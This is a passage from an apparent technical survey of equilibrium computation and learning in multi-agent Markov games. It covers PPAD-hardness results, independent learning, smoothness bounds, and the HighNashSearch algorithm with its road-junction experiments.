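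A stationary policy is easier to store and describe than V-learning's output, and discounted Markov games always have a stationary Nash equilibrium. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that finding an approximate one that holds from every state is PPAD-complete. Hardness follows from one-shot games, so their new result was that adding states doesn't make the problem harder. They defined a function that raises the probability of each action according to how much the agent would gain by always taking it in that state. It leaves a joint policy unchanged exactly when that policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium. Finding an approximate fixed point of such a function is a PPAD problem, so, as in one-shot games, the task is probably not NP-hard.

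In one-shot games, an equilibrium becomes easy to compute if we replace Nash equilibria with coarse correlated equilibria (CCE). Daskalakis and colleagues showed in 2022 that this replacement doesn't make the problem easy for stationary policies, and Yujia Jin, Vidya Muthukumar and Aaron Sidford independently proved a similar result. Finding an approximate perfect stationary CCE is PPAD-hard even with only two agents, one moving at a time, and a fixed discount factor and error tolerance.

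| What the joint policy may depend on | Computing an approximate CCE with known rules | Learning one from samples |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| Current state and time step | Efficient | Efficient, with SPoCMAR |
| Whole history | Efficient | Efficient, with V-learning |

The proof uses turn-based games because correlation has no effect in them. A stationary CCE draws a new joint recommendation at every step, based only on the current state. In each state of a turn-based game, only one agent's action affects rewards and transitions. If the agents instead randomise independently, each with the same action probabilities as before, their returns don't change, and neither does the highest return either can get by deviating. Every stationary CCE of a turn-based game therefore gives a stationary Nash equilibrium, so an efficient algorithm for finding stationary CCEs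 would also find stationary Nash equilibria in these games.

The keep-or-send game from the section on early algorithms shows why the time step matters. Its only stationary equilibrium requires both agents to randomise with exactly the right probabilities. If policies may depend on the time step, the agents can treat the game as ending after 17 steps and work backwards, each choosing its own best action at every step. After step 17, they always keep. This plan requires no randomising, and neither agent can gain more than $12 \times 0.75^{17} \approx 0.09$ by deviating from it. A stationary policy can't use different actions at different times, so the agents' probabilities have to balance against one another. In a large game, finding such probabilities can be as hard as any problem in PPAD.

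In July 2026, *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* showed that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-complete in games where both agents affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions, even when each agent has two actions. The problem is therefore hard in games where correlation matters, as well as in turn-based games.

The proof builds a game from a logic circuit, with a state for each variable. The agent that doesn't control transitions earns 1 when its action matches the controller's, so if the controller takes one action nearly all the time, the other agent copies it. The controller's immediate reward gives it no reason to prefer either action, so it chooses based on the value of the next state. The construction sets these values so that the controller's choices obey the circuit's gates, which forces a solution to the circuit even if the agents'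 actions are strongly correlated.

No-regret learning finds a CCE efficiently if we relax this problem slightly and let the agents draw one shared random number before play, which they use to choose a stationary joint policy for the whole game. The shared number correlates what the agents do in different states, which a stationary CCE can't do because it draws each recommendation independently.

### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

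These hardness results are strongest for perfect equilibria. A non-perfect equilibrium only limits what an agent can gain on average over the starting states, so it allows serious errors in a small share of them and might violate a few of the circuit's gates. To prove hardness at a fixed tolerance, Daskalakis and colleagues therefore assumed the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, named after probabilistically checkable proofs, which states that it is PPAD-hard even to find values that approximately satisfy all but a small constant fraction of a circuit's gates. The 2026 result for a single controller used the same assumption.

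OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026, in "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). "Quasilinear" means the translation between problems makes them only slightly larger, a stronger property than these hardness results need. The proof implies that computing stationary CCE to within a fixed tolerance is PPAD-hard in both the perfect and the non-perfect version. Some later work still assumes the conjecture, including *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026), which studies markets that allocate goods without money.

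### Learning without shared randomness

V-learning and SPoCMAR both rely on shared random numbers to play their output. Agents in a one-shot game don't need them, since the average of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium if each has low regret. For Markov games, Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Sham Kakade proved in 2023 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee low regret for all agents in every game when they learn independently, unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. This is true even if the algorithm's designer knows the game's rules.

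Independent play over $T$ episodes produces a mixture of $T$ joint policies, and within each one the agents randomise separately. Anagnostides and colleagues studied sparse mixtures of this kind in one-shot games. In a Markov game, an agent can watch the others during an episode and work out which of the $T$ policies they are using. Suppose $T$ is a million and the episode repeats a one-shot game 10,000 times. An agent that updates its beliefs after each action can predict the others' next actions with probabilities that are off by less than 3 percentage points on average, and then play a best response. If doing this isn't profitable, the agents must already be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game at most steps, and finding one is PPAD-hard.

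Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, found what independent learners can still achieve. Their agents share no random numbers and never see one another's policies or rewards. After $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the average of their play is a CCE with tolerance of order

$$T^{-3/(3H+1)},$$

even against deviations that depend on the whole history. To reach a tolerance ε, the agents need about $(1/\varepsilon)^{H+1/3}$ episodes. At ε = 0.1, ignoring other factors, that is about 215 episodes when $H = 2$ and more than 20 billion when $H = 10$.

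Discounting limits this growth. The agents can ignore rewards after about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so for a fixed $\gamma$ the exponent grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, and the total time is quasi-polynomial. The theorem covers agents that know the exact value of each of their actions after every episode. A second version covers agents that see only their own states, actions and costs, but it also requires that play can reach the relevant states often enough.

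Yorulmaz and colleagues also proved that, under the "Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD" that Rubinstein assumed, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute such sparse mixtures to high accuracy in every discounted game. V-learning avoids this limit because it draws a new visit at every step, so its output can mix exponentially many joint policies.

OpenAI's models proved that the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which concerns logical formulas, is false, as Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). The lower bounds on high-welfare equilibria by Braverman, Ko and Weinstein and by Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani assume this hypothesis, so they are no longer supported. Lower bounds based on planted cliques are unaffected. The PPAD version of the hypothesis, which concerns path-following problems, may survive. Any such problem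 can be turned into a logical formula of nearly the same size, so a much faster algorithm for formulas would refute the PPAD version too, but a slightly faster one would not.

### Markov potential games

Independent learning works much better in a Markov potential game. This is a potential game whose function $\Phi$ depends on the joint policy and tracks returns instead of one-shot payoffs:

$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi).$$

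The definition usually requires this from every starting state. The simplest examples are games in which all agents share one reward, where $\Phi$ is the common return.

In policy gradient methods, an agent repeatedly adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own return fastest. In a Markov potential game, the same adjustment also raises $\Phi$ fastest. When all the agents adjust at once in small steps, they therefore jointly increase $\Phi$, though no agent needs access to it. Stefanos Leonardos, Will Overman, Ioannis Panageas and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2021 that, with exact gradients, the agents reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in a number of steps that grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. Learning from samples takes longer but is still polynomial, provided play keeps visiting every state. The equilibrium is stationary, which doesn't contradict the hardness results because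 the games in those proofs have no potential function.

A Markov game can fail to be a potential game even if the one-shot game at every state is one. In the keep-or-send game, only one agent acts in each state, so that agent's reward serves as a potential there. But over the whole game, the agents' best responses form a cycle, so no potential function exists, because it would have to increase with every change and still return to its starting value.

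### Guarantees that leave the equilibrium open

Policy gradient in the stag hunt can satisfy the convergence theorem and still reach the worse equilibrium. Suppose the agents hunt stag with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Each agent raises its own probability only if the other's is above 3/4. With very small steps, the agents reach Stag/Stag if $p + q$ starts above 1.5 and Hare/Hare if it starts below. If both starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, the agents reach Stag/Stag only one time in eight.

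V-learning does not steer agents towards the better equilibrium either. With one state and one step, it reduces to agents running separate bandit algorithms at the same time. If both agents start by playing each action half the time, Hare gives a higher average reward, which pushes them towards Hare/Hare. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) proves a sample bound for Markov games in which agents affect one another only through an aggregate of their actions. Its theorem guarantees an approximate CCE but does not specify which one, although Barman and Ligett's algorithm can find a near-best correlated equilibrium in one-shot games of this kind.

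In zero-sum self-play, it doesn't matter which equilibrium the algorithm selects. In other games, a designer could make Nash value iteration choose the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) with the highest total value across players at each state, but this can lower welfare over the whole game, as it did for correlated-Q.

The main obstacle to learning a high-welfare equilibrium is computation rather than a lack of samples. If the number of joint actions is manageable, agents can explore until they have an accurate model of every state they can reach, and the designer can then search the model for a good equilibrium. That search is computationally hard in the worst case, even for one-shot games. Jothimurugan and colleagues search through joint policies in order of welfare and use zero-sum self-play only to learn how to punish deviations.

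### Smoothness bounds

If an algorithm can't choose among equilibria, a designer may still be able to show that none of them is very bad. Roughgarden's 2015 paper on the price of anarchy gives a general method. Let $a^*$ be the joint action with the highest welfare. A game with nonnegative payoffs is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if, for every joint action $a$,

$$\sum_i u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \lambda\, W(a^*) - \mu\, W(a).$$

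The left side adds up what each agent would get by switching alone to its part of the best outcome. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by switching, so $W(a)$ is at least as large as the left side. Rearranging gives

$$W(a) \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\, W(a^*).$$

The argument considers only deviations to a fixed action $a_i^*$, which are exactly the deviations that a CCE rules out. The bound therefore applies to every CCE, and to the average welfare of no-regret learners once their regret is small. With a tolerance of ε, the guaranteed welfare falls by at most $n\varepsilon/(1+\mu)$ for $n$ agents. The best-known application uses a version of the bound for costs to show that, if the delay on each road grows linearly with traffic, total travel time in every CCE is at most 2.5 times the minimum.

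The stag hunt is smooth with $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 4/3$:

| Current joint action | Total from switching alone to Stag | Required total, $8 - \tfrac{4}{3}W(a)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 8 | −2.7 |
| One hunts stag | 4 | 4 |
| Both hunt hare | 0 | 0 |

This guarantees $1/(1 + 4/3)$, or 43%, of the optimum. The true figure is 75%, because an agent can always get 3 by hunting hare. The smoothness bound is lower because it uses only switches to Stag.

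In principle, the method extends to Markov games by treating each complete policy as one action and replacing payoffs with returns. If the inequality holds for every joint policy, it limits the welfare loss of both V-learning's output and every Nash equilibrium. In 2022, Dingyang Chen, Qi Zhang and Thinh Doan used this idea to give the first price of anarchy bound for Markov potential games. Their bound applies to a policy gradient method based on best responses.

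A Markov game can have only low-welfare equilibria even when the one-shot game at each state is efficient. In the earlier game where agent 1 chooses between ending play with L and moving to a second state with R, suppose L gives the agents rewards of (2, 1000) and both agents receive 3 in the second state whatever they do. Each state is efficient on its own, because L is best for both agent 1 and total welfare in the first state, and the agents' choices don't affect rewards in the second. But in the whole game, agent 1 prefers R, because 3 is more than 2. The only equilibrium outcome therefore has a welfare of 6, while the optimum is 1,002. A useful welfare bound for a Markov game must also limit how much one agent can harm the others by changing which states they reach.

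## Searching in order of welfare and checking for profitable deviations

HighNashSearch, an algorithm that Jothimurugan and colleagues published in 2022, uses the structure of the agents' goals to narrow the search for a good equilibrium. It learns a limited list of cooperative plans, ranks them by social welfare and checks them in that order. For each plan, it computes how much each agent could gain by deviating if all the others then punished that agent. It returns the first plan that passes this check, along with the punishments. As far as its designers knew, nobody had studied this problem in a learning setting before, except for one-step games.

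### Four cars at a junction

The main example is the road junction from the first section. The blue, green and orange cars drive west with blue in front, and the black car drives south across their path. Each attempt to move forward one place fails 5% of the time. The cars have the following goals, and each must also avoid collisions.

| Car | Goal |
|---|---|
| Black | Cross before green and orange |
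| Blue | Cross before black, and stay a car length ahead of green and orange |
| Green | Cross before black |
| Orange | Cross before black |

The return $J_i$ is the probability that car $i$ achieves its goal, so all four returns are on the same scale, from 0 to 1, and their average is the expected share of cars that succeed. This average counts every goal equally, regardless of how much the car's user cares about it.

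Black's goal conflicts with green's and orange's, so at most three cars can succeed. If black waits for all the others to pass, three succeed and the average welfare is about 0.75. But blue has to leave a gap behind it, and by the time black reaches the junction, the others can't close that gap in time. Black can therefore drive through it, so the plan is not an equilibrium. A plan in which blue crosses first and black second, ahead of green and orange, has a welfare of about 0.5.

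### Goals as graphs

Each user writes a goal in SPECTRL, a specification language with four constructions, which Jothimurugan and colleagues define as follows:

- **achieve** $b$: reach a state in which condition $b$ holds.
- $\phi$ **ensuring** $b$: satisfy goal $\phi$ while $b$ holds in every state.
- $\phi_1 ; \phi_2$: satisfy $\phi_1$, then $\phi_2$.
- $\phi_1$ **or** $\phi_2$: satisfy at least one of the two.

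Black's goal becomes "achieve (black is across, green and orange are not) ensuring (no collision)". A user could write a reward function instead, but reward functions are hard to design by hand and tend to make the stages of a task hard to see.

HighNashSearch uses those stages to turn each goal into a graph with no loops. The vertices are subgoals, meaning sets of states to reach, and the edges are safe ways to get from one subgoal to the next. Black's graph has one edge, from the start to the states in which black has crossed ahead of green and orange, and black must not collide on the way. Blue's graph also has one edge, with the extra condition that blue keeps its distance. A goal with several stages has a longer graph, and an "or" in the goal adds branches.

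The algorithm then combines the graphs. It picks a set of active cars, whose goals it will try to satisfy together, and builds a product graph in which each vertex lists one subgoal per active car. Along each edge, at least one car reaches its next subgoal while the rest keep their current ones. With black and blue active, there are three routes from start to finish:

| Route | Can both cars succeed? |
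|---|---|
| Blue reaches its subgoal on the first edge, black on the second | Yes |
| Black reaches its subgoal on the first edge, blue on the second | No, because blue can no longer cross before black |
| Both reach their subgoals along a single edge | Yes, if blue crosses before black |

HighNashSearch doesn't need to identify hopeless routes in advance, because the plans it learns for them will score badly. It repeats the construction for every set of active cars. Without the smaller sets, it would find only plans meant to satisfy every car, which is impossible at this junction.

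### Learning the plans

For each edge of each product graph, HighNashSearch learns one deterministic joint policy. It uses ordinary Q-learning and treats all the cars as a single agent, which gets a reward of 1 when the cars complete the edge safely. This includes the inactive cars, so the joint policy can make the black car stand still while the other three cross.

The algorithm learns a policy for each edge in order, starting from the initial vertex, because training on a later edge requires the states in which the cars will begin it. If several edges lead to the same vertex, the algorithm averages their final states into one starting distribution. It then chains the edge policies along each route. The resulting plan needs a little memory to record which edge the cars are on.

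If all four cars have one-edge graphs, this means learning 175 edge policies, which combine into 149 plans. The number of plans depends only on the goals and the number of agents. The number of deterministic joint policies, by contrast, is at least of the order of

$$|A|^{|S|^{H-1}},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of joint actions, $|S|$ the number of states and $H$ the number of steps. With 16 joint actions, ten states and three steps, that is already about $10^{120}$.

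Finally, the algorithm simulates each plan to estimate every car's chance of success, and ranks the plans by average welfare.

### Punishing a car that deviates

These plans are usually not equilibria, because the algorithm learned them as if all the cars were cooperating. The algorithm therefore adds a punishment strategy $\tau_{ij}$ for each pair of cars. Car $i$ follows the plan until another car departs from it. If car $j$ is the first to do so, car $i$ switches to $\tau_{ij}$ for the rest of play. The folk theorem relies on the same idea, and in its simplest version the threats also need not be credible.

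Adding punishments doesn't change a plan's welfare, since nobody carries them out if all the cars comply. The algorithm can also choose the punishments for each car separately, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one agent at a time. For car $j$, it computes

$$\text{dev}_j = \min_{\tau} \max_{\pi_j'} J_j,$$

the best chance of success that car $j$ can get by choosing its own policy $\pi_j'$ when the others punish any deviation as harshly as they can. If the harshest punishments cannot make the plan an ε-Nash equilibrium, no others can.

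This is the value of a two-player zero-sum game between car $j$ and all the other cars. HighNashSearch accepts the plan if its estimate of this value satisfies

$$\widetilde{\text{dev}}_j \le J_j + \varepsilon - \delta \quad \text{for every car } j,$$

where $\delta$ is a bound on the estimation error. In the experiments, ε was 0.06 and $\delta$ was 0.01. In the plan where black waits for the other three, $J_{\text{black}}$ is 0, so the algorithm rejects the plan if black could succeed more than 5% of the time by deviating. Black can do so by driving through the gap.

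In the plan where blue and black succeed, green and orange fail, but the others can stop them from doing better by deviating. For example, if green rushes forward while blue is still short of the junction, blue can stop in front of green until black is across. Blue would then fail too, but the calculation ignores any loss to the agents carrying out the punishment.

The plans must be deterministic so that the cars can recognise a deviation. If black's plan were to move with probability 1/2, black could move every time and no single move would prove that it had deviated. The cars must also see one another's chosen actions as well as their positions, because a car that stays in place when it should have moved may have disobeyed, or may have tried to move and failed.

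The zero-sum game treats the punishers as one player, but the best punishment may require them to randomise together, which they can do only if they share random numbers that the deviator cannot see. This same obstacle makes equilibria of repeated games with three agents hard to compute. Without shared random numbers, the deviator may gain more than the algorithm calculated, and the plan may not be an ε-Nash equilibrium. Jothimurugan and colleagues define a separate strategy for each punisher without explaining where these numbers would come from. They are not needed if the best punishment is deterministic.

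### Reward machines

Methods for zero-sum Markov games need a reward at each step that depends only on the current state, but whether a car achieves its goal depends on the whole journey. HighNashSearch therefore uses reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. A reward machine has a finite number of states that record progress towards a goal, and it gives rewards as that progress changes.

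Black's machine gives a reward of 1 when black gets across ahead of green and orange. If black later collides, the machine gives −1 and enters a state where it can never give another reward. The total is 1 if black achieves its goal and 0 otherwise, so black's expected total reward equals its chance of success. The same construction works for every SPECTRL goal, though the number of machine states can grow exponentially with the length of the goal.

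To check whether car $j$ gains by deviating, the algorithm builds a larger game whose state records where the cars are, which edge of the plan they are on, the state of car $j$'s reward machine, and whether car $j$ has deviated. Until car $j$ deviates, the punishers follow the plan whatever they choose. The algorithm solves this game backwards from the last step, using a linear program at each state, as in minimax-Q.

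### Samples and guarantees

To solve these games, HighNashSearch must first estimate the transition probabilities. Starting from the initial state, it tries every joint action $K$ times, adds any new states it reaches to a queue, and repeats the process for each state in the queue. It does this only once and reuses the estimates for every plan. Sampling this way requires a simulator that can restart from any visited state, which is possible with traffic software but not with real cars. Some self-play methods don't need restarts but use somewhat more samples.

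Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-p$, every estimated deviation value is within $\delta$ of the true value after

$$O\left(\frac{|S|^3 |M|^2 |Q|^4 |A| H^4}{\delta^2} \log\frac{|S||A|}{p}\right)$$

steps, where $|M|$ is the largest number of memory states in any plan and $|Q|$ is the number of states in the largest reward machine. Halving $\delta$ quadruples this bound, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 16. A later summary in the paper divides by $\delta$ instead of $\delta^2$, but the proof gives the square. At $\delta = 0.01$, the two differ by a factor of 100.

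HighNashSearch is therefore sound, meaning that with probability at least $1-p$, any plan it returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The acceptance rule subtracts $\delta$ because the estimated deviation value may be too low. The estimate may also be too high, so the algorithm can reject a valid plan. With the settings above, it is guaranteed to accept a plan only if punishments can turn that plan into a 0.04-Nash equilibrium. The check in a 2021 workshop version by Jothimurugan and colleagues does not subtract $\delta$. With high probability, it rejects any plan that punishments cannot turn into an $(\varepsilon+\delta)$-Nash equilibrium and accepts any plan that they can turn into an $(\varepsilon-\delta)$-Nash equilibrium.

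The experiments used far fewer samples than the theorem requires, so the proof does not cover them. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a 5% chance of failure, the paper's formula sets $K$ at about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ for a game with 100 states, 16 joint actions, ten steps, four memory states and three reward machine states. The experiments used $K = 1{,}000$. That is probably enough in practice for cars whose moves either work or fail, since the estimate of a 95% success rate would typically be off by less than one percentage point.

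Running time is a more serious limit. It grows as

$$2^{O(n|\phi| \log(n|\phi|))},$$

multiplied by a polynomial in the other quantities, where $n$ is the number of agents and $|\phi|$ is the length of the longest goal. Checking one plan takes time polynomial in the size of the larger game, but there can be exponentially many plans. With ten cars that each have a one-edge graph, the algorithm would have to learn 989,527 edge policies and rank more than 204 million plans. It can stop checking as soon as one plan passes, but it has to learn all the edge policies before it can rank the plans.

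### Results at the junction

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared HighNashSearch with two other methods on five sets of goals. They ran each method ten times per set, with a limit of 24 hours per run.

The first baseline, Nash value iteration (NVI), estimates the same model and works backwards from the last step. At each state, it selects the highest-welfare Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Unlike the similarly named algorithm in the previous section, it doesn't use exploration bonuses. The second baseline, MAQRM, uses a form of Q-learning to train all the cars at once, each on the rewards from its own reward machine. It isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

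The table gives average welfare, with the number of completed runs in brackets if it was below ten.

| Goals | Cars | HighNashSearch | NVI | MAQRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two cars try to beat a third, and it tries to beat them | 3 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 2. The main example, but blue need not keep its distance | 4 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 3. The main example | 4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 4. All three goals are compatible | 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 (4) | 0.23 |
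| 5. Two cars try to beat three, and the three try to beat them | 5 | 0.58 | 0.05 (7) | None finished |

The largest gain any car could make by deviating averaged no more than 0.01 for HighNashSearch and 0.02 for NVI, but between 0.20 and 0.51 for MAQRM. These estimates come from training a new policy for each car against the others' fixed policies, which could miss a better deviation, so the true gains could be larger. Even so, the estimates show that MAQRM was far from equilibrium.

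In the first test, the single car starts one place closer to the junction than the other two. Welfare would be about 0.67 if the single car let both of them go first, but it would gain by driving on. HighNashSearch therefore returns a plan with lower welfare, in which only that car succeeds.

The second and third tests give the clearest evidence that NVI selects poor equilibria. They differ only in whether blue must keep its distance. Dropping that requirement cannot reduce the welfare of any joint policy, since every journey that met the stricter goal also meets the looser one. Yet NVI's welfare fell from 0.45 to 0.04 when it was dropped, so NVI selected a much worse equilibrium. Jothimurugan and colleagues had warned that choosing the best equilibrium at each state may not maximise total welfare (see the section on early algorithms).

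With five cars, HighNashSearch's welfare of 0.58 is close to the 0.6 it would be if three cars succeeded in every episode. NVI's welfare of 0.05 means that one car succeeds every four episodes on average.

NVI did better in the fourth test, where the cars can all succeed if they cross in the right order. But it finished only four runs in the time allowed, while HighNashSearch finished all ten. HighNashSearch's welfare also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.15. That would be consistent with two or three runs in which one of the three cars failed.

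Some of the difference in welfare between HighNashSearch and NVI may come from the threats HighNashSearch allows, not from a better search. NVI's policies depend only on the current state, the reward machines and the time step, so they cannot punish a car just because it deviated earlier. They also have to form an equilibrium from every state, while HighNashSearch can use threats that its agents might not want to carry out. However, HighNashSearch used slightly fewer samples than NVI in every junction test, from about 1.8 million steps with three cars to 62 million with five.

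### A straight track and a small grid

In an appendix, Jothimurugan and colleagues report testing the methods in two other environments. In the first, three agents start together at one end of a straight track and try to reach the other end. Moves fail 5% of the time, as at the junction.

| Goals on the track | HighNashSearch | NVI | MAQRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents finish | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
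| Agent 1 finishes before agent 0, and agent 2 finishes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| The same, but agent 0 must also finish | 1.00 | 1.00 (8) | 0.81 |
| Agents 0 and 1 race each other, and agent 2 finishes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Agent 0 reaches halfway before agent 1 but finishes after it, and all finish | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| The same, but agent 2 must also finish before agent 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

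In the race, at most two of the three agents can succeed, and HighNashSearch reached that maximum. MAQRM came close to it, but one agent could have deviated and raised its chance of success by 0.57. High welfare is easy to achieve if the agents' policies don't have to form an equilibrium.

The second environment is a four-by-four grid in which two agents start at opposite corners and visit a series of locations without colliding. Their goals are always compatible. On the five tasks, in order of increasing length, the results were:

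| Task | HighNashSearch | NVI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.00 (8) |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.00 (4) |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 (7) |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.13 |

MAQRM ran out of time on all five tasks. HighNashSearch did slightly worse than NVI on the first three tasks but much better on the longest. Its welfare also fell on the longest task, perhaps because the agents must complete every edge in the chain, so small chances of failure add up.

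In Jothimurugan and colleagues' last two track tests and last grid task, HighNashSearch found plans in which the agents nearly always succeed, while NVI's welfare was at most 0.33. Their results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that NVI achieves similar welfare when all the agents can succeed.

### Good equilibria outside the list

HighNashSearch guarantees that any plan it returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium, but it may miss the equilibrium with the highest welfare because it ranks only the plans it has learned.

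Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that this happens in the second junction test, where blue doesn't have to keep its distance. Blue can cross into the middle of the junction and wait until green and orange catch up. That leaves no gap for black, so blue, green and orange can all succeed in equilibrium. But HighNashSearch does not consider this plan and returns one in which only two cars succeed.

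The omission comes from how the algorithm learns. While it trains the plan for blue, green and orange, it also controls black and can make black stay put. Blue then gains nothing by waiting, and many joint policies give the three cars almost the same chance of success. HighNashSearch keeps only one policy for each edge. If black can exploit that plan, the algorithm rejects it without looking for an equally good one that black cannot exploit. The ten runs averaged 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is consistent with eight runs near 0.5 and two near 0.75. The search may therefore have occasionally found a three-car equilibrium by luck.

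Learning one edge at a time can also exclude good plans. Each edge policy maximises the chance of completing that edge, even if a slightly riskier policy would leave the cars better placed for the next one.

HighNashSearch may return nothing, even though every game with a fixed number of steps has a Nash equilibrium. In a single round of matching pennies, every deterministic plan has a loser who could win by switching, and the game ends before anyone can punish the switch. The algorithm would therefore reject every plan.

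A designer could widen the search by learning several policies for each edge, or by using the result of a failed check. When the black car drives through the gap, for example, the algorithm could retrain the other three cars while the black car tries to exploit them. Jothimurugan and colleagues expect that changing components of their method could overcome such limits, but they did not test any changes.

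### Planning with PRISM-games

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the task becomes planning instead of learning. PRISM-games is a model checker, a program that takes a complete model of a system and checks whether the system satisfies a property written in logic, or computes the probability that it does. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes how PRISM-games computes Nash and correlated equilibria and chooses among them by social welfare or fairness.

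To study the four-car junction with PRISM-games, a user would have to supply the 5% chance that a move fails, whereas HighNashSearch estimates it. PRISM-games also uses a stricter equilibrium concept. According to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), the equilibrium methods in PRISM-games produce subgame-perfect Nash equilibria that are optimal for social welfare. All the threats in such an equilibrium are credible.

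The two approaches are similar because HighNashSearch also builds a model of every state it can reach before it checks any plan. A designer could give that model to a planner and skip the list of candidate plans. The planner would then need to allow for estimation errors, as HighNashSearch does with $\delta$. NVI is a simple version of this approach, and its poor results on several tests show that an accurate model does not guarantee a good equilibrium.

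Goals without a time limit are difficult for both approaches. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* notes that for some of these goals the planning problem is undecidable even with finitely many states, so no algorithm can solve every case. It lists efficient approximate methods for such goals as an open problem. HighNashSearch avoids this difficulty by fixing the number of steps in advance. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a later tutorial on how single agents and groups learn from logical goals, also separates the fundamental limits on learning without a fixed horizon from practical methods for fixed-horizon goals.

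### Later work on learning from logical goals

Later researchers have moved away from listing and checking plans. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses reward machines for agents whose interests partly conflict. According to Adalat and colleagues, its methods learn models of the other agents and reuse each experience for several states of the reward machine. The methods converge to the Q-values of a Nash equilibrium under additional assumptions.

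Adalat and colleagues call HighNashSearch a "bespoke enumerate-and-verify procedure" and study a different problem, in which each agent has a goal and a target probability of achieving it, such as reaching a location without a collision at least 75% of the time. They look for an equilibrium in which a chosen agent meets its target, regardless of total welfare. To find one, they train the agents with standard learning methods, most of which use neural networks, and reward each agent at the end of an episode if it has achieved its goal.

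After training, the policies stay fixed for 1,000 new episodes. With 95% confidence, an agent's true chance of success is within about 4.3 percentage points of the share of those episodes in which it succeeded. This bound can certify that an agent meets its target, however the training went, without a model of the game.

Adalat and colleagues' equilibrium check is much weaker than HighNashSearch's. They continue training one agent at a time while the others' policies stay fixed, then add up the improvements they find. They acknowledge that this cannot certify an ε-Nash equilibrium, since a short search may miss a profitable deviation. In three of their eight tests, the search for each agent lasted only three training rounds of 512 steps, after about 200,000 steps of initial training.

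In six of the eight tests, the agent selected for its high success rate achieved its goal more than 90% of the time. The other agents often did badly. In a version of the apple-gathering game Harvest, the four agents' success rates were 82%, 61%, 0.1% and 0.5%, an average of about 36%. The deviation search in that game also found total gains of about 0.21, well above the target tolerance of 0.05. Only two tests, a coin-collecting game and a repeated stag hunt, had all agents meet their targets with certainty margins in every run.

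Among other methods, they tried Nash-Q, set to choose the equilibrium with the highest total value at each state. They proved that it converges in games with a fixed horizon if the agents keep trying all the joint actions and if small errors in the estimates cause only small changes in the payoffs of the selected equilibrium. The second condition can fail when two equilibria have almost the same total value, because a small error can then change which one is selected. Nash-Q finished only the stag hunt and ran out of time after 96 hours on each of the other games. In the stag hunt, both agents achieved their goal in all the test episodes, but they had the same goal, so the selection rule didn't have to resolve any conflict between their interests.

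Some targets cannot be met at any equilibrium, as in their pursuit game. A guard had to catch an intruder with probability at least 0.3, but the intruder could hold that probability to about 0.13 whatever the guard did. In any 0.05-Nash equilibrium, the guard therefore succeeds with probability at most about 0.18, since otherwise the intruder could gain more than 0.05 by switching to that strategy. Without a change to the game, more training could not have produced an equilibrium that met the target.

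## Steering deep reinforcement learning towards better equilibria

HighNashSearch tries every joint action in every state it can reach, which is impossible in a game with millions of states. Deep reinforcement learning handles such games by training neural networks that generalise from the states agents have visited to similar ones. Most of these methods are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and standard methods often converge to a poor one.

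### Why exploring agents choose the safe action

In an actor-critic algorithm, each agent has an actor network that chooses its actions and a critic network that estimates returns. After the agents play joint action $a$ in state $s$, training makes agent $i$'s action more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, $Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s)$. This is the estimated return from $a$ minus the agent's average return from $s$. The other agents' actions come from their current policies, so an action has a high advantage only if it works well with what those agents do now, which is almost random early in training.

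In the stag hunt, Stag has a higher expected payoff than Hare only if the partner plays Stag with probability above 3/4, so two hunters who start out acting at random both shift towards Hare. Each hunter's shift makes Stag less attractive to the other.

Many implementations also add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness to keep agents exploring. If the bonus has coefficient $\tau$ and the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, a hunter does best to hunt stag with probability

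$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4q-3)/\tau}}.$$

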